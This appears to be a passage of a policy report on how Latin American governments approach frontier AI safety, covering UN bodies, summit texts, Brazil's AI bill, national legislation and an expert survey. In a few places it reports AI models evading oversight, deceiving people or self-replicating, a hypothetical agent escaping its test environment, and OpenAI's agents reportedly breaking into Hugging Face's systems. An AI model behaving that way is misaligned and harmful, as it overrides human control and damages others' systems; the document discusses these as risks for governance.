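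The region has a stronger position on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose members write its reports. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists four people from the region among the panel's 40 members: Ludermir again, Loreto Bravo of Chile, Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis. They hold 10% of the seats, slightly more than the region's share of the world's population. They serve in a personal capacity, so their governments cannot instruct them.

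The region is weakest in the network of AI safety institutes. The network grew out of the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (South Korea's presidential office, 2024), in which the European Union and ten countries, none of them Latin American, agreed to work together on the science of AI safety. A day later, Chile and Mexico joined the wider ministerial statement, in which governments planned to share test data and good practice through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". No Latin American country was on the 2025 membership list that CEBRI republished, and none appears to have joined by mid-2026.

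The ministers in Seoul gave the region an opening to contribute by recognising that testing methods must take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. MiJaBench, from a Brazilian team, is an example of such work. Brazil's planned centre for trustworthy AI could represent the country in the network if the government gives it that task.

### How the UN panel and the Global Dialogue began

At the UN, Latin American diplomats were involved from the beginning. Governments had promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The General Assembly's president chose Costa Rica and Spain to co-facilitate the negotiations on how both would work, which meant looking for wording that every delegation could accept.

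They succeeded in August 2025, when the Assembly adopted their resolution by consensus. *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United Nations' account of the meeting, records a statement by Iraq's delegate on behalf of the Group of 77. He said the Group had shown "considerable flexibility" but warned others not to mistake this for giving up on capacity-building and a real say for developing countries.

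In October 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres invited experts to apply for the panel. He proposed 40 of them on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. Its delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

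The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay and the United States voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine objected to the Russian member. The UN's account names only the opponents and abstainers, so it doesn't show how many of the region's other states supported the panel.

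Several Latin American governments defended it in the debate. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote "on such an important matter". Mexico also regretted the vote and praised the balance of disciplines and regions among the experts. Spain's delegate also spoke for Costa Rica, and El Salvador's also spoke for Estonia, its co-chair in the Global Dialogue. The UN's account includes no explanation from Paraguay.

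Paraguay made the same choices as the United States on these texts. Neither country is on the Paris list, both voted against the panel, and both endorsed the New Delhi text in the same month as that vote. Paraguay may have had its own reasons each time, and it took a different position from the United States on AI in nuclear command. Argentina, by contrast, did not vote against the panel or endorse the New Delhi text.

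### The Global Dialogue and its summary

Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia prepared the first Global Dialogue. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported that they wanted it to connect existing initiatives rather than replace them. They also invited governments and other participants to co-chair the discussions on the dialogue's four themes, one of which was safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

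The co-chairs published a summary after the meeting. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives an attendance of more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. (The co-chairs themselves later spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.)

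On CADE's account, the themes that recurred in the summary were:

- AI divides between countries
- capacity and infrastructure
- human rights and the protection of children
- international cooperation that includes companies and civil society

The co-chairs also recorded calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, so that developing countries can shape and govern AI as well as use it. The Group of 77 had asked for something similar. CADE's article reports nothing from the summary about safe AI, but the article is short and could have left out a whole chapter on the subject.

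Participants discussed frontier risk. Richardson (2026), in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*, notes that several leaders, including Ireland's president, warned that the top AI companies were moving towards systems that improve themselves, with less human control. They thought only the UN had the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds. Richardson names no Latin American among them.

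At a side event on Latin America and the Caribbean, by contrast, speakers concentrated on what the region lacks. Delegates from the Cayman Islands, a British territory, said that AI companies were arriving but the jobs went to outsiders because local people had no training for them. Participants asked for knowledge and monitoring, policy dialogue, training, and a collective regional voice. Richardson attended only some of the events, so her notes are an incomplete record of the meeting.

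The United States took part in Geneva, although it had called the Dialogue an overreach five months earlier. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

### Procedural roles and votes

Costa Rica, El Salvador and Uruguay have all held positions that let their diplomats influence outcomes. A co-facilitator decides which compromise to propose, and a co-chair prepares the outline and writes the summary. The Group of 77 evidently thought this influence mattered, since its negotiators complained in April 2026 that the co-chairs' outline left out the proposed AI fund.

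A chair has to stay neutral. If El Salvador had used the role to promote its own light approach to regulation, other delegations would soon have objected. A chair's statements also may not reflect their country's priorities. At a press briefing before Geneva, López presented the sessions on AI's opportunities and the digital divide, while Tammsaar presented the ones on interoperability, safety and human rights, but they had probably just divided up a list.

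Costa Rica's work has had the clearest effect. The country helped to create the UN panel through a resolution while consensus was still possible, six months before the United States demanded a vote. The panel's independent experts, who got their mandate from that resolution, have since warned governments of "catastrophic outcomes", a danger that the region's own AI declarations don't mention.

The region's votes have mattered less so far. Assuming that all 32 of its states other than Paraguay voted for the panel, the Assembly would still have appointed the experts, by 85 votes to 34, if those states had all voted against it. The region could tip a closer vote, but a General Assembly resolution on AI would still not bind developers or the states where they are based.

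Small states can lose their vote in the Assembly, because a member that owes the UN two full years of contributions may not vote there. At the meeting that appointed the panel, the Assembly noted that Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to bring its debt back below that limit.

### Expertise and material assets

Latin American experts sit on the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel and the UN Scientific Panel, but their influence on either body's text is hard to detect from outside. The region's governments have made less use of expertise in setting technical standards, and Globethics cites a regional index that finds Latin America poorly represented in the bodies that write those standards. Ludermir has seats on two of the main international projects, which suggests that organisers draw on a small pool of people.

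Material assets could be more powerful, because a developer or a foreign government needs them. The most promising asset is access to a large market. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. Meta switched off its generative AI tools in the country, then agreed to inform users better and make objecting easier. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August. A regulator overseeing a market of more than 200 million people can change a large developer's behaviour, though users may temporarily lose a service.

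The dispute was about privacy, and Brazil acted alone, but a government could use the same method to demand evidence of safety tests before a ministry buys a model. Paraguay or Honduras would find this harder than Brazil, because a company could more easily do without their markets. If several countries adopted a common purchasing rule, the company would lose more by leaving.

Minerals give the region less leverage over AI developers than they seem to. Chile is the world's largest copper producer, and Chile and Argentina are both major lithium producers. Data centres need a lot of copper, and their backup batteries often contain lithium. But both metals have many other buyers, and a mining company can't control where a trader resells them. To put pressure on AI developers, Chile would have to restrict exports in general, which would reduce its own government's revenue before it affected the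 developers.

Electricity and land for data centres connect the region more directly to AI safety. If a company trained a frontier model in Paraguay to use the country's hydropower, Paraguay could make safety tests a condition of the contract, and its legislature would have jurisdiction over the work. But the company could choose another country, and governments that compete for investment are reluctant to add conditions. Argentina advertises that it imposes no such conditions. The region also attracts little of the world's AI investment, so it has few projects to which it could attach conditions.

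None of the four summit texts mentions minerals. They describe energy as something AI consumes or could help manage, never as something a supplier might withhold. In the UN's account of the vote on the panel, no Latin American government linked such assets to safety. In Geneva, the Group of 77 called data a "strategic resource", but it asked for help developing it and did not threaten to restrict it. Latin American governments may bargain more openly in private trade talks, but in public AI diplomacy they have asked for access to other countries' assets far more than they have bargained with their own.

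### Kenya and India

Kenya and India, which also belong to the Group of 77 and were both at Bletchley Park, are useful comparisons because they took different routes to influence. The table also lists the partners that France included in its 2026 G7 discussions on AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

| | Brazil | Chile | Mexico | Kenya | India |
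|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit texts endorsed, out of four | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Nominee to the International AI Safety Report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Members of the UN Scientific Panel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In the network of safety institutes, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Host of one of the four summits | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Partner in France's G7 discussions | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

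Kenya is in the network, while Brazil, Chile and Mexico are not. Its economy is much smaller than theirs and it has no frontier laboratory, so neither wealth nor an AI industry explains its membership. Kenya did not sign the Seoul statement of intent but joined later, which suggests that a Latin American government with a suitable public body could do the same. The benefits to Kenya are harder to establish. It can follow the work of better-funded institutes, but there is no public sign that it has changed how they test models.

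Kenya can also draw on the African Union, whose AI strategy gives African governments a common text to cite abroad. Still, African representatives in Geneva complained that host countries often refuse visas to their experts, according to Richardson. Latin American governments have common texts too, but others take little notice of them, as the Paris declaration shows.

Taking part in the G7 discussions may be of more practical use to Brazil than signing a summit declaration, because the participants discussed how to share information about AI incidents. A government without a safety institute has few other ways to get that information. Chile and Mexico were not among the partners.

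India gained influence by hosting the New Delhi summit, which it organised around seven themes, most of them about access, skills and growth. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also wrote a foreword to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, where he described safety as closely tied to inclusion for India and the Global South. No Latin American minister has had a comparable platform. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put the boost to investment in India at $200 billion, but found the week "thinner on binding commitments" and reported mixed feelings among those who had hoped for a new path for middle powers.

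Vaishnaw's foreword illustrates the gap between hosting a summit and making safety policy. He highlighted tests of models, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commitments to act when a model crosses them, but the declaration his government put forward a few weeks later includes none of these. India may not have wanted to include them, or it may have dropped them to get the United States and China to endorse the same text, which they had not done in Paris.

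Brazil has shown that it can bring governments together, though outside the safety summits, as when BRICS leaders agreed their statement on AI in Rio. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. A Latin American government that hosted a later summit could put frontier testing on the agenda and still devote more of the programme to inclusion. If it wanted both Washington and Beijing to endorse the result, it would probably face the same pressure to keep every commitment voluntary.

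## Whether the region backs rules on AI models

A summit host collects signatures by asking for little, so a signature alone does not show whether a government would accept a rule on AI models. Bills, treaty proposals, votes and formal objections are better evidence. They fit on a scale of six positions:

- No position: the government has taken no public step of its own on how to make advanced AI safe.
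- Support for principles: it has endorsed aims such as safe AI or human oversight without settling who must do what.
- Support for voluntary testing: it wants developers to test frontier models, but they may refuse.
- Support for binding duties on developers: it has proposed or approved a law or treaty that would make developers test models, report on them or reduce their risks.
- Support for limits on training or release: it wants a power to stop a developer, for example by withholding a licence.
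- Open opposition: it has voted against such rules, dissociated itself from them or argued against them in public.

Paraguay would be supporting principles if it endorsed a text on "safe AI", but it would be imposing a binding duty if its legislature required the company behind the Asunción chatbot to hand over test results before any hospital bought the model.

On this scale, a declaration by the whole region is evidence of a government's position only if that government objected to it, since a government with no opinion can let the text pass. A state moves from "no position" to "open opposition" only on the basis of a documented act, never because it made no statement.

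### What Chile and Mexico signed in Seoul

The ministerial statement from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 went further on frontier models than any Latin American declaration has. Chile and Mexico signed it but Brazil did not, according to the list in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The ministers said a model could pose severe risks by giving meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight. It could evade oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or replicating and adapting without explicit human approval. These behaviours cover much of what researchers mean by loss of control, so two Latin American governments have endorsed language on a danger that the region's joint texts leave out.

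They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe if nobody took steps to reduce them. Suppose two models can both help a novice make a pathogen, but one refuses reliably and the other complies after a few rewordings. Both would cross the Seoul threshold, and the second model's developer would have to do more to reduce the risk. A threshold based on computation could miss both models if they were small enough.

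The ministers asked much less of themselves than their description of the dangers might suggest. They recognised a role in setting up frameworks to manage risks from frontier models available in their jurisdictions. This role applies to Chile and Mexico, where people use these models but do not develop them. But the ministers recognised a role in promoting outside evaluations only for models developed in their own countries, which excluded Chile and Mexico. They affirmed the "particular responsibility of developers" without attaching a duty to it.

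They hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready before the Paris summit of February 2025, but the Paris text does not mention frontier models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* called the thresholds "red lines", a stronger term than the ministers used. It also quoted Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, as saying that companies would themselves set the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model.

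Chile and Mexico therefore supported voluntary testing when they signed the statement. Both countries have changed presidents since then, and the signatures do not bind the new presidents.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty is binding and open to countries outside Europe. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations, and Uruguay appears to have signed in September 2025. Taking part in negotiations does not commit a government to anything, and not signing is weak evidence of opposition, since a foreign ministry may have other priorities or be waiting to see who else joins.

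Even a ratification would be weak evidence of support for rules on frontier models, because the convention has no separate category for general-purpose models and no compute threshold. It applies to AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must have a way to assess and reduce risks and, where appropriate, require tests before a system's first use. They must also consider whether to ban certain uses.

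The convention covers public bodies more fully than developers. Parties must apply it to their own authorities but can choose other means of dealing with private companies. It excludes national defence and most research and development on systems that are not yet available. If Paraguay joined, it would have to ensure that a public hospital in Asunción using an AI model respected patients' rights, but the treaty would largely not cover the model's training abroad.

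A party could still argue that a model nobody can control threatens everything the convention protects, and pass a strict testing law on that ground. The convention permits such a law but does not require one. Joining is therefore a binding commitment in general, but on the narrower question of rules on AI models it counts only as support for principles.

### Brazil's bill

Brazil's framework bill, PL 2338/2023, which the Senate approved in December 2024, comes closer to regulating AI models themselves than any other major text in the region. It covers general-purpose AI, systemic risk and serious incidents.

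The developer of a general-purpose system would have to assess its likely risks, including systemic risk. If it found systemic risk, then before selling the system it would have to document its tests and any risks it could not remove. Article 42 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities. Levy Daniel also points to a safety section that requires documentation and "trust evaluations", and to a detailed method for assessing the impact of algorithms.

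However, "systemic risk" means something different in Brazil than in Europe. Brazil's senators tied it to significant harm to fundamental rights, not to a model's capabilities, and set no compute threshold. If a model could help to make a pathogen but nobody has misused it, the number of operations used to train it may be enough to bring its developer under the European rules. A Brazilian regulator would have to show that the capability threatens a right, such as the right to life, and the developer could dispute that. But the Brazilian definition could cover a small model that does widespread harm.

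The senators were also willing to regulate training, though to protect authors rather than for safety reasons. According to The Rio Times' *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), Article 62 would make developers publish a summary of the protected content they used, and Article 65 would make them pay for it. The amount would take account of the developer's size and the effect on competition with the original work.

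These rules depend on what material a developer used for training, not on what its model can do, so they are not model-level rules. But they would bind many of the same companies, and they show that Brazilian legislators are willing to regulate training. It is not settled whether the bill applies to developers in the United States, which would matter at least as much for safety tests as for copyright.

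The bill is not yet law. The Chamber of Deputies received it in March 2025 and created a special committee to examine it. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote pending an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later the vote was postponed again, until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026).

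Meanwhile, legislators kept adding proposals to the bill, with 37 attached by 1 October, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). On 5 November the committee was still waiting for an opinion from its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, and no date for a vote had been announced, according to The Rio Times. That made the bill unlikely to pass before the end of 2026.

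If the Chamber changes the text, the Senate must consider it again. Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, so even if it were published on 31 December 2026, its main duties would not apply until the end of 2028.

The delay is weak evidence of what deputies think about duties on developers, because Motta attributed it to the need for an agreement with the Senate, and elections interrupt many kinds of legislation. The Senate's approval is evidence only of senators' support for binding duties.

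### Chile, Peru, Mexico and Colombia

The table compares the main national texts in four other countries as of mid-2026. All four took the European Union's AI Act as a model.

| Country | Text | Status | Approach | Compute threshold or loss-of-control provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Bill 16821-19 | Before Congress | Stricter duties for high-risk uses, with test settings for new products | Neither |
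| Peru | Law 31814 of 2023 and its 2025 regulation | In force | Risk levels for uses, with a ban on autonomous weapons | Neither |
| Mexico | "Semáforo de riesgos" (risk traffic light), led by the governing party, Morena | Bill | Risk levels for uses | Neither |
| Colombia | Government bill 043 of 2025 | Bill | Risk levels for uses | Neither |

Brazil's bill also lacks both provisions. Legislators in these five countries therefore seem to have copied Europe's rules on uses of AI and left out its rules on the most capable models, as is often claimed about Latin America.

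However, the five texts are a small part of the region's legislative activity, and a text can deal with part of a danger without naming it. For example, if an AI agent left its test environment and shut down a Brazilian hospital's network, that could well be a serious incident under Article 42, although the developer would report it only after the damage was done.

Peru passed its AI law in July 2023, before the European Union had agreed the final version of its rules on general-purpose models. Peruvian legislators therefore could not have left out those final rules by choice, but the officials who wrote the 2025 regulation could have added them.

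In May 2024, President Boric's government in Chile signed a statement in Seoul endorsing thresholds for severe risk, but the bill it sent to Congress that month contains none. Perhaps the government thought that such thresholds belonged in countries with frontier developers, or perhaps the officials who negotiated the statement had nothing to do with the bill.

Some bills would impose duties on developers for reasons unrelated to dangerous capabilities. A Costa Rican bill that ChatGPT wrote would require developers to reduce bias and audit their algorithms regularly. Levy Daniel criticises the bill for giving no further steps. These duties would probably fall mainly on local software firms.

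Legal experts have warned that European-style duties on documentation, testing and incident reports could strain regulators and small companies, according to Digital Watch's *Latin American AI proposals draw on EU risk-based regulation*. The warning concerns the duties the region has copied, not the rules for frontier models it left out, which would apply to almost no local firms.

### When the companies asked for limits

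On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). France, which called the meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for international action.

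Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, and called for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways for states to verify what frontier models can do (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio went further and asked for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). A licence counts as a limit on training or release on the scale.

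The United States rejected this direction. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council to share good practice rather than establish "a global regulatory scheme", according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador wanted better regulation and closer cooperation, with equal weight given to development and security.

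One speaker, Clément Delangue, co-founder of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, gave countries without frontier laboratories a reason to be cautious about rules on AI models. He described how OpenAI's agents had broken into the company's systems, and said it had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A ministry in Lima or Tegucigalpa might conclude that it needs strong models with few restrictions to defend itself. That would be an argument about who gets access to models, and a government could accept it and still require developers to test their models first.

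The governments of Panama and Colombia, which both had seats on the Council, had set out general positions earlier in the year. On 1 September, Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha, proposed five principles for international AI governance: safety, responsibility, human oversight, respect for human rights and dignity, and fair access to benefits. He also warned against leaving the technology's capabilities to a few states or companies, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *Canciller de Panamá pide una nueva arquitectura de gobernanza mundial*.

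Martínez-Acha told the Council's ten elected members that lacking a veto did not mean lacking a voice or power. His list gives safety and inclusion equal standing but creates no duty for developers. Panama also has little time left to use its seat, as its term ends in December 2026 (La Estrella de Panamá's *Mulino exige mayor presencia para América Latina*).

Colombia took a more radical position. While chairing a UN Security Council session in June, President Gustavo Petro proposed an international treaty to regulate AI. He called privately owned AI and burning fossil fuels "los dos hechos que pueden acabar con la humanidad" (the two things that could end humanity), according to Radio Santa Fe's *Petro urgió al Consejo de Seguridad de la ONU regular la inteligencia* (2026).

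Petro's argument was mostly about ownership, however. He objected to five private interests controlling AI, whether American or Chinese, and warned of inequality and disinformation. A treaty could end that control and still let a state-owned laboratory train an untested model. The proposal, as Radio Santa Fe reported it, supports binding rules but does not specify developers' duties. Petro's term ended on 7 August, nearly seven weeks before the September meeting, and his proposal does not commit the next government.

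Both speeches came before the briefing, so neither was a response to the companies. In that week's General Assembly debate, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The subject has spread quickly, but a country might mention AI either to request computing power or to call for licences.

It is unclear whether any Latin American government has taken a position on the separate calls, some from within the industry, to slow frontier AI development. A slower pace would give testers more time and poorer countries a chance to catch up, but it could also delay tools that hospitals and schools want. A government's position would show which of these effects it considers more important.

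### Official support for red lines

Latin American governments have supported red lines most clearly on weapons, for example at Belén and in the vote on nuclear command. Peru's law prohibits autonomous weapons, and Brazil's bill would do the same. Martínez-Acha said in his September speech that decisions about life and death must stay under human control.

All of these prohibit particular uses of AI. A red line for models might instead bar a company from releasing a system that can copy itself without permission, or from continuing to train one that has tried to evade its overseers. The Seoul statement lists both kinds of behaviour as sources of severe risk, but Chile and Mexico agreed only to help work out where the thresholds should be.

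Prominent individuals have gone further than their governments. Juan Manuel Santos, president of Colombia until 2018, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal for governments to agree on international limits on AI by the end of 2026. He was no longer in office, so his signature is not evidence of official policy.

Amodei's proposed ban on using AI for biological weapons is probably the red line that Latin American governments could accept most easily. Nearly all of them already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, so they would give up nothing. But a ban on use would not by itself stop a criminal group from asking a model for instructions. To be effective, the ban would also need a rule requiring developers to test whether their models can provide such instructions and to block them from doing so.

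### A judgement for each state

The table gives the highest position that a documented act supports. It leaves out votes on military AI, which concern how armed forces use the technology.

| State | Position | Main evidence | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Binding duties, in the Senate only | Approval of PL 2338 | Not law, and "systemic risk" depends on harm to rights |
| Colombia | Binding rules, under Petro | Treaty proposal of June 2026 | No stated duties for developers, and a new government |
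| Chile, Mexico | Voluntary testing | Seoul statement of 2024 | Earlier presidents signed it |
| Panama | Principles | Five principles of September 2026 | No duty attached to them |
| Uruguay | Principles | Paris statement of 2025 | The Council of Europe convention says little about models |
| Costa Rica, Peru | Principles | New Delhi declaration of 2026 | The declaration does not mention risk |
| Paraguay | Principles, but opposed to the UN panel | New Delhi declaration and vote of February 2026 | The panel studies AI and cannot regulate it |
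| El Salvador | No clear position | Its own AI law and its role in the Global Dialogue | A co-chair has to stay neutral |
| Argentina | Closest to open opposition | Rejection of the Santa Marta paragraph on AI | The paragraph was not about frontier models |

Bolivia, Cuba, Guatemala, Guyana, Suriname, and Trinidad and Tobago also signed in New Delhi, so they count as supporting principles. For most of the remaining states, including much of the Caribbean, the evidence does not establish a position on AI models. Some may have spoken in meetings that drew little press coverage.

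None of these acts was a call to limit training or release, so no state in the table is as far along the scale as Bengio's proposal for licences. Brazil's place also depends on treating the Senate's position as the country's. If only the executive counted, Brazil would drop to support for principles, based on the Bletchley declaration and the BRICS statement.

Argentina is the only government whose conduct comes close to resistance, and the evidence is indirect. It rejected the Santa Marta paragraph, which included due diligence and impact assessment, so it would probably also object to compulsory tests of frontier models. But Argentina has not yet had to vote on such tests, and it might view a duty on a few foreign companies differently from one on firms it hopes to attract.

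Paraguay's vote against the UN panel is even less direct evidence of resistance to rules on AI models. It would be much better evidence than anything Paraguay or Argentina has done so far if either refused to let a ministry ask for a developer's test results before buying a model.

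## Why frontier risk is rarely on the regional agenda

Few Latin American governments have opposed rules on AI models, so opposition probably isn't why their joint declarations rarely mention frontier risk. A subject gets into a declaration if the hosts put it on the agenda, or if a delegation proposes it and no other government blocks it. The simplest explanation would be that nobody raises frontier risk because people in the region don't know about it.

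### Whether the region is unaware

The best evidence against this comes from a 2026 Geneva Graduate Institute study. Ebner and colleagues surveyed 17 people, including diplomats, policymakers, technical experts, academics, and staff of companies, civil-society groups and intergovernmental organisations. Twelve had advisory roles. The researchers also interviewed experts, but don't give their names or number in the main text. Their percentages for Latin America are all multiples of one ninth, so nine people probably answered the regional questions.

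Of the 17 respondents, 14 (82%) rated their worry about catastrophic AI risk at six or above on a scale from 1 to 10. The study gives no separate figure for Latin America, but only three respondents gave a lower rating. If the nine from Latin America were among the 17, at least six of them rated their worry at six or above.

Respondents also judged seven risks by their severity and by their probability over five years in the region where they work. Combining the two gave this order:

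1. Military use
2. Cyber disruption of critical infrastructure
3. Large-scale false information and socioeconomic disruption (equal)
4. Growing hostility between states
5. Loss of control or malfunction
6. Help with biological weapons

When the researchers took into account governments' capacity to manage each risk, false information and socioeconomic disruption rose to second place. Loss of control ranked low, but 59% of respondents rated its impact as high or very high.

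The experts' ranking is similar to what the region's governments already work on. They have campaigned on military AI at the UN, and disinformation is the only emergency for which the Santo Domingo roadmap has specific plans. An official who shared these experts' worries could therefore leave frontier models off the agenda. Critical infrastructure is the exception, since it came second in the survey but is missing from the roadmap's planned outputs.

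Interviewees who discussed Latin America mentioned armed groups, privacy, false information and jobs. One believed that people badly underrated AI's potential to help make dangerous biological agents and new illegal drugs.

Asked what most limits their region's ability to prepare for future risks, the 17 respondents most often chose a lack of political priority, followed by legal authority and funding. The first answer is almost circular, because it leaves open why politicians have other priorities. The regional answers were gloomy about cooperation:

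| Question | Answer | Share | Probable number, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the lack of a regional framework a constraint? | Yes | 77.8% | 7 |
| How likely is real convergence on AI standards within two to three years, from 1 to 5? | 2 | 55.6% | 5 |
| How effective is informal diplomacy, from 1 to 5? | 1 or 2 | 44.4% | 4 |
| Which cross-border issues are most urgent? | Critical infrastructure, organised crime and misinformation | 44.4% | 4 |

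With nine respondents, one changed answer moves a result by 11 percentage points. People who agree to answer questions about catastrophic AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues. The researchers also acknowledge that they surveyed too few women, that many respondents skipped the open questions, and that they concentrated on Brazil, Argentina, Colombia and Uruguay, which are among the region's most digitally advanced countries. The experts almost certainly answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident that might have led them to rank loss of control higher.

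The study therefore shows that some well-placed people are worried, but not what ministers think. The votes on Mexico's nuclear resolution are better evidence about governments. Twenty-seven states in the region supported a text that warns of catastrophe, so at least their foreign ministries know the argument.

### The hosts and the officials they invite

UNESCO's main text on AI is a recommendation on ethics, and CAF is a development bank that has helped pay for Latam-GPT. Neither is responsible for testing frontier models. If these mandates explain why frontier risk is rarely on the regional agenda, the same government would discuss it when another host raises it but leave it out when UNESCO and CAF convene the meeting.

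In May 2024, Chile and Mexico signed the Seoul statement, which describes models that deceive people and evade oversight. Five months later, both took part in the Montevideo summit, whose declaration doesn't mention such models.

The choice of ministry could also affect whether frontier risk is raised. Disarmament diplomats drafted Mexico's resolution on nuclear command, while officials responsible for science or digital policy usually attend the ethics summits. At the Brookings webinar, Kraprayoon described something similar in Southeast Asia, where he thought governments often attached AI safety to older technology policy concerns, such as protecting children online. A ministry that has spent years on digital access will probably treat AI as an access issue too.

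But technology ministers were the main participants in the Seoul ministerial meeting, which suggests that they will discuss frontier risk if the host asks them to. The host therefore probably matters more than the ministry. The Mexican case also differs in more than the ministry involved, because the resolution concerned other countries' weapons and required Mexico to give up nothing.

Hosts' mandates can't fully explain why frontier risk is rarely on the regional agenda. CELAC's leaders left it out of their declarations, although neither UNESCO nor CAF convenes their summits. Legislators in Chile, Peru, Mexico and Colombia also wrote AI texts with no compute threshold or provision on loss of control.

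### A region that buys its AI

Soto, Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025*, measure how little of the AI industry is in the region. The 19 countries in the index account for 6.6% of the world's GDP and 8.8% of its population but receive only 1.12% of global investment in AI. That is about a sixth of what their share of GDP would suggest. (In a foreword, the head of ECLAC cites another study that puts investment at a quarter of the expected level.)

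People in the region nevertheless use AI heavily. ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025* (2025) reports that they make 14% of the world's visits to AI websites, which exceeds their share of internet users. A government whose citizens use AI made elsewhere has good reason to regulate how it is used and to ask for better access. The Group of 77's requests in Geneva fit this explanation well, as does the promise at Cartagena to build advanced models in Spanish and Portuguese.

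Fear of missing out may be another reason frontier risk is rarely on the agenda. Kraprayoon said that policymakers he had spoken to in Southeast Asia were now more anxious about being left behind than about what AI could do. Latin American ministers who look at the investment figures could easily feel the same.

The lack of frontier developers in Latin America is a weak reason to ignore frontier risk. No Latin American state has nuclear weapons, yet the region has campaigned against them for decades. Kenya has no frontier laboratory, but it joined the international network of AI safety institutes. A country without frontier developers has fewer companies to regulate, but it could still ask other governments to regulate theirs.

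### Rights law and the European template

Latin American lawyers who work on AI can draw on an established regional system of human rights law. Globethics and its partners regard the American Convention on Human Rights, the judgments of the Inter-American Court and the standards of the Inter-American Commission as direct sources of state obligations. The system is well suited to claims by people who have lost a benefit because of a biased algorithm, since they can identify the decision, the authority responsible and the right at stake. It is less suited to the risk that a model might one day help someone start an epidemic, because that risk has no victim yet.

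This tradition fits the vocabulary of the regional declarations, and it is also compatible with work on frontier risk. A catastrophe would violate the right to life on an enormous scale, and the same Globethics paper calls for binding law on AI and for foresight about models with both civilian and military uses.

The European template explains national bills better than it explains regional declarations, because ministers adopted the Santiago text before the EU finished its AI Act. It only partly explains the bills, since most legislators could have copied the Act's duties for developers of the most capable models but didn't. If they thought those duties were irrelevant in countries without frontier developers, the region's position as a buyer of AI matters more than the template.

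### Specialists and money

Few people could brief a delegation on frontier models, and they live in a handful of countries. Soto and colleagues found that Brazil and Mexico have 68% of the active AI researchers in the countries they studied. Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Chile and Argentina together produce 90% of publications. Eleven of the 19 countries offer no doctoral programme in AI. Basic AI literacy is spreading, but specialised skills are only a quarter as common.

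If a shortage of specialists keeps frontier risk off the agenda, the governments of countries with the strongest research should engage most. Brazil, Chile and Mexico fit this pattern, since each endorsed at least one of the two summit texts on frontier risk. But Brazil and Chile were the only states from the region that attended the Bletchley Park summit, and Britain chose the guests. Their research strength may have earned them an invitation without making their governments more interested in the subject. Argentina is a clear exception, because it probably has the region's largest AI safety community, yet its government comes closest to opposing rules on models.

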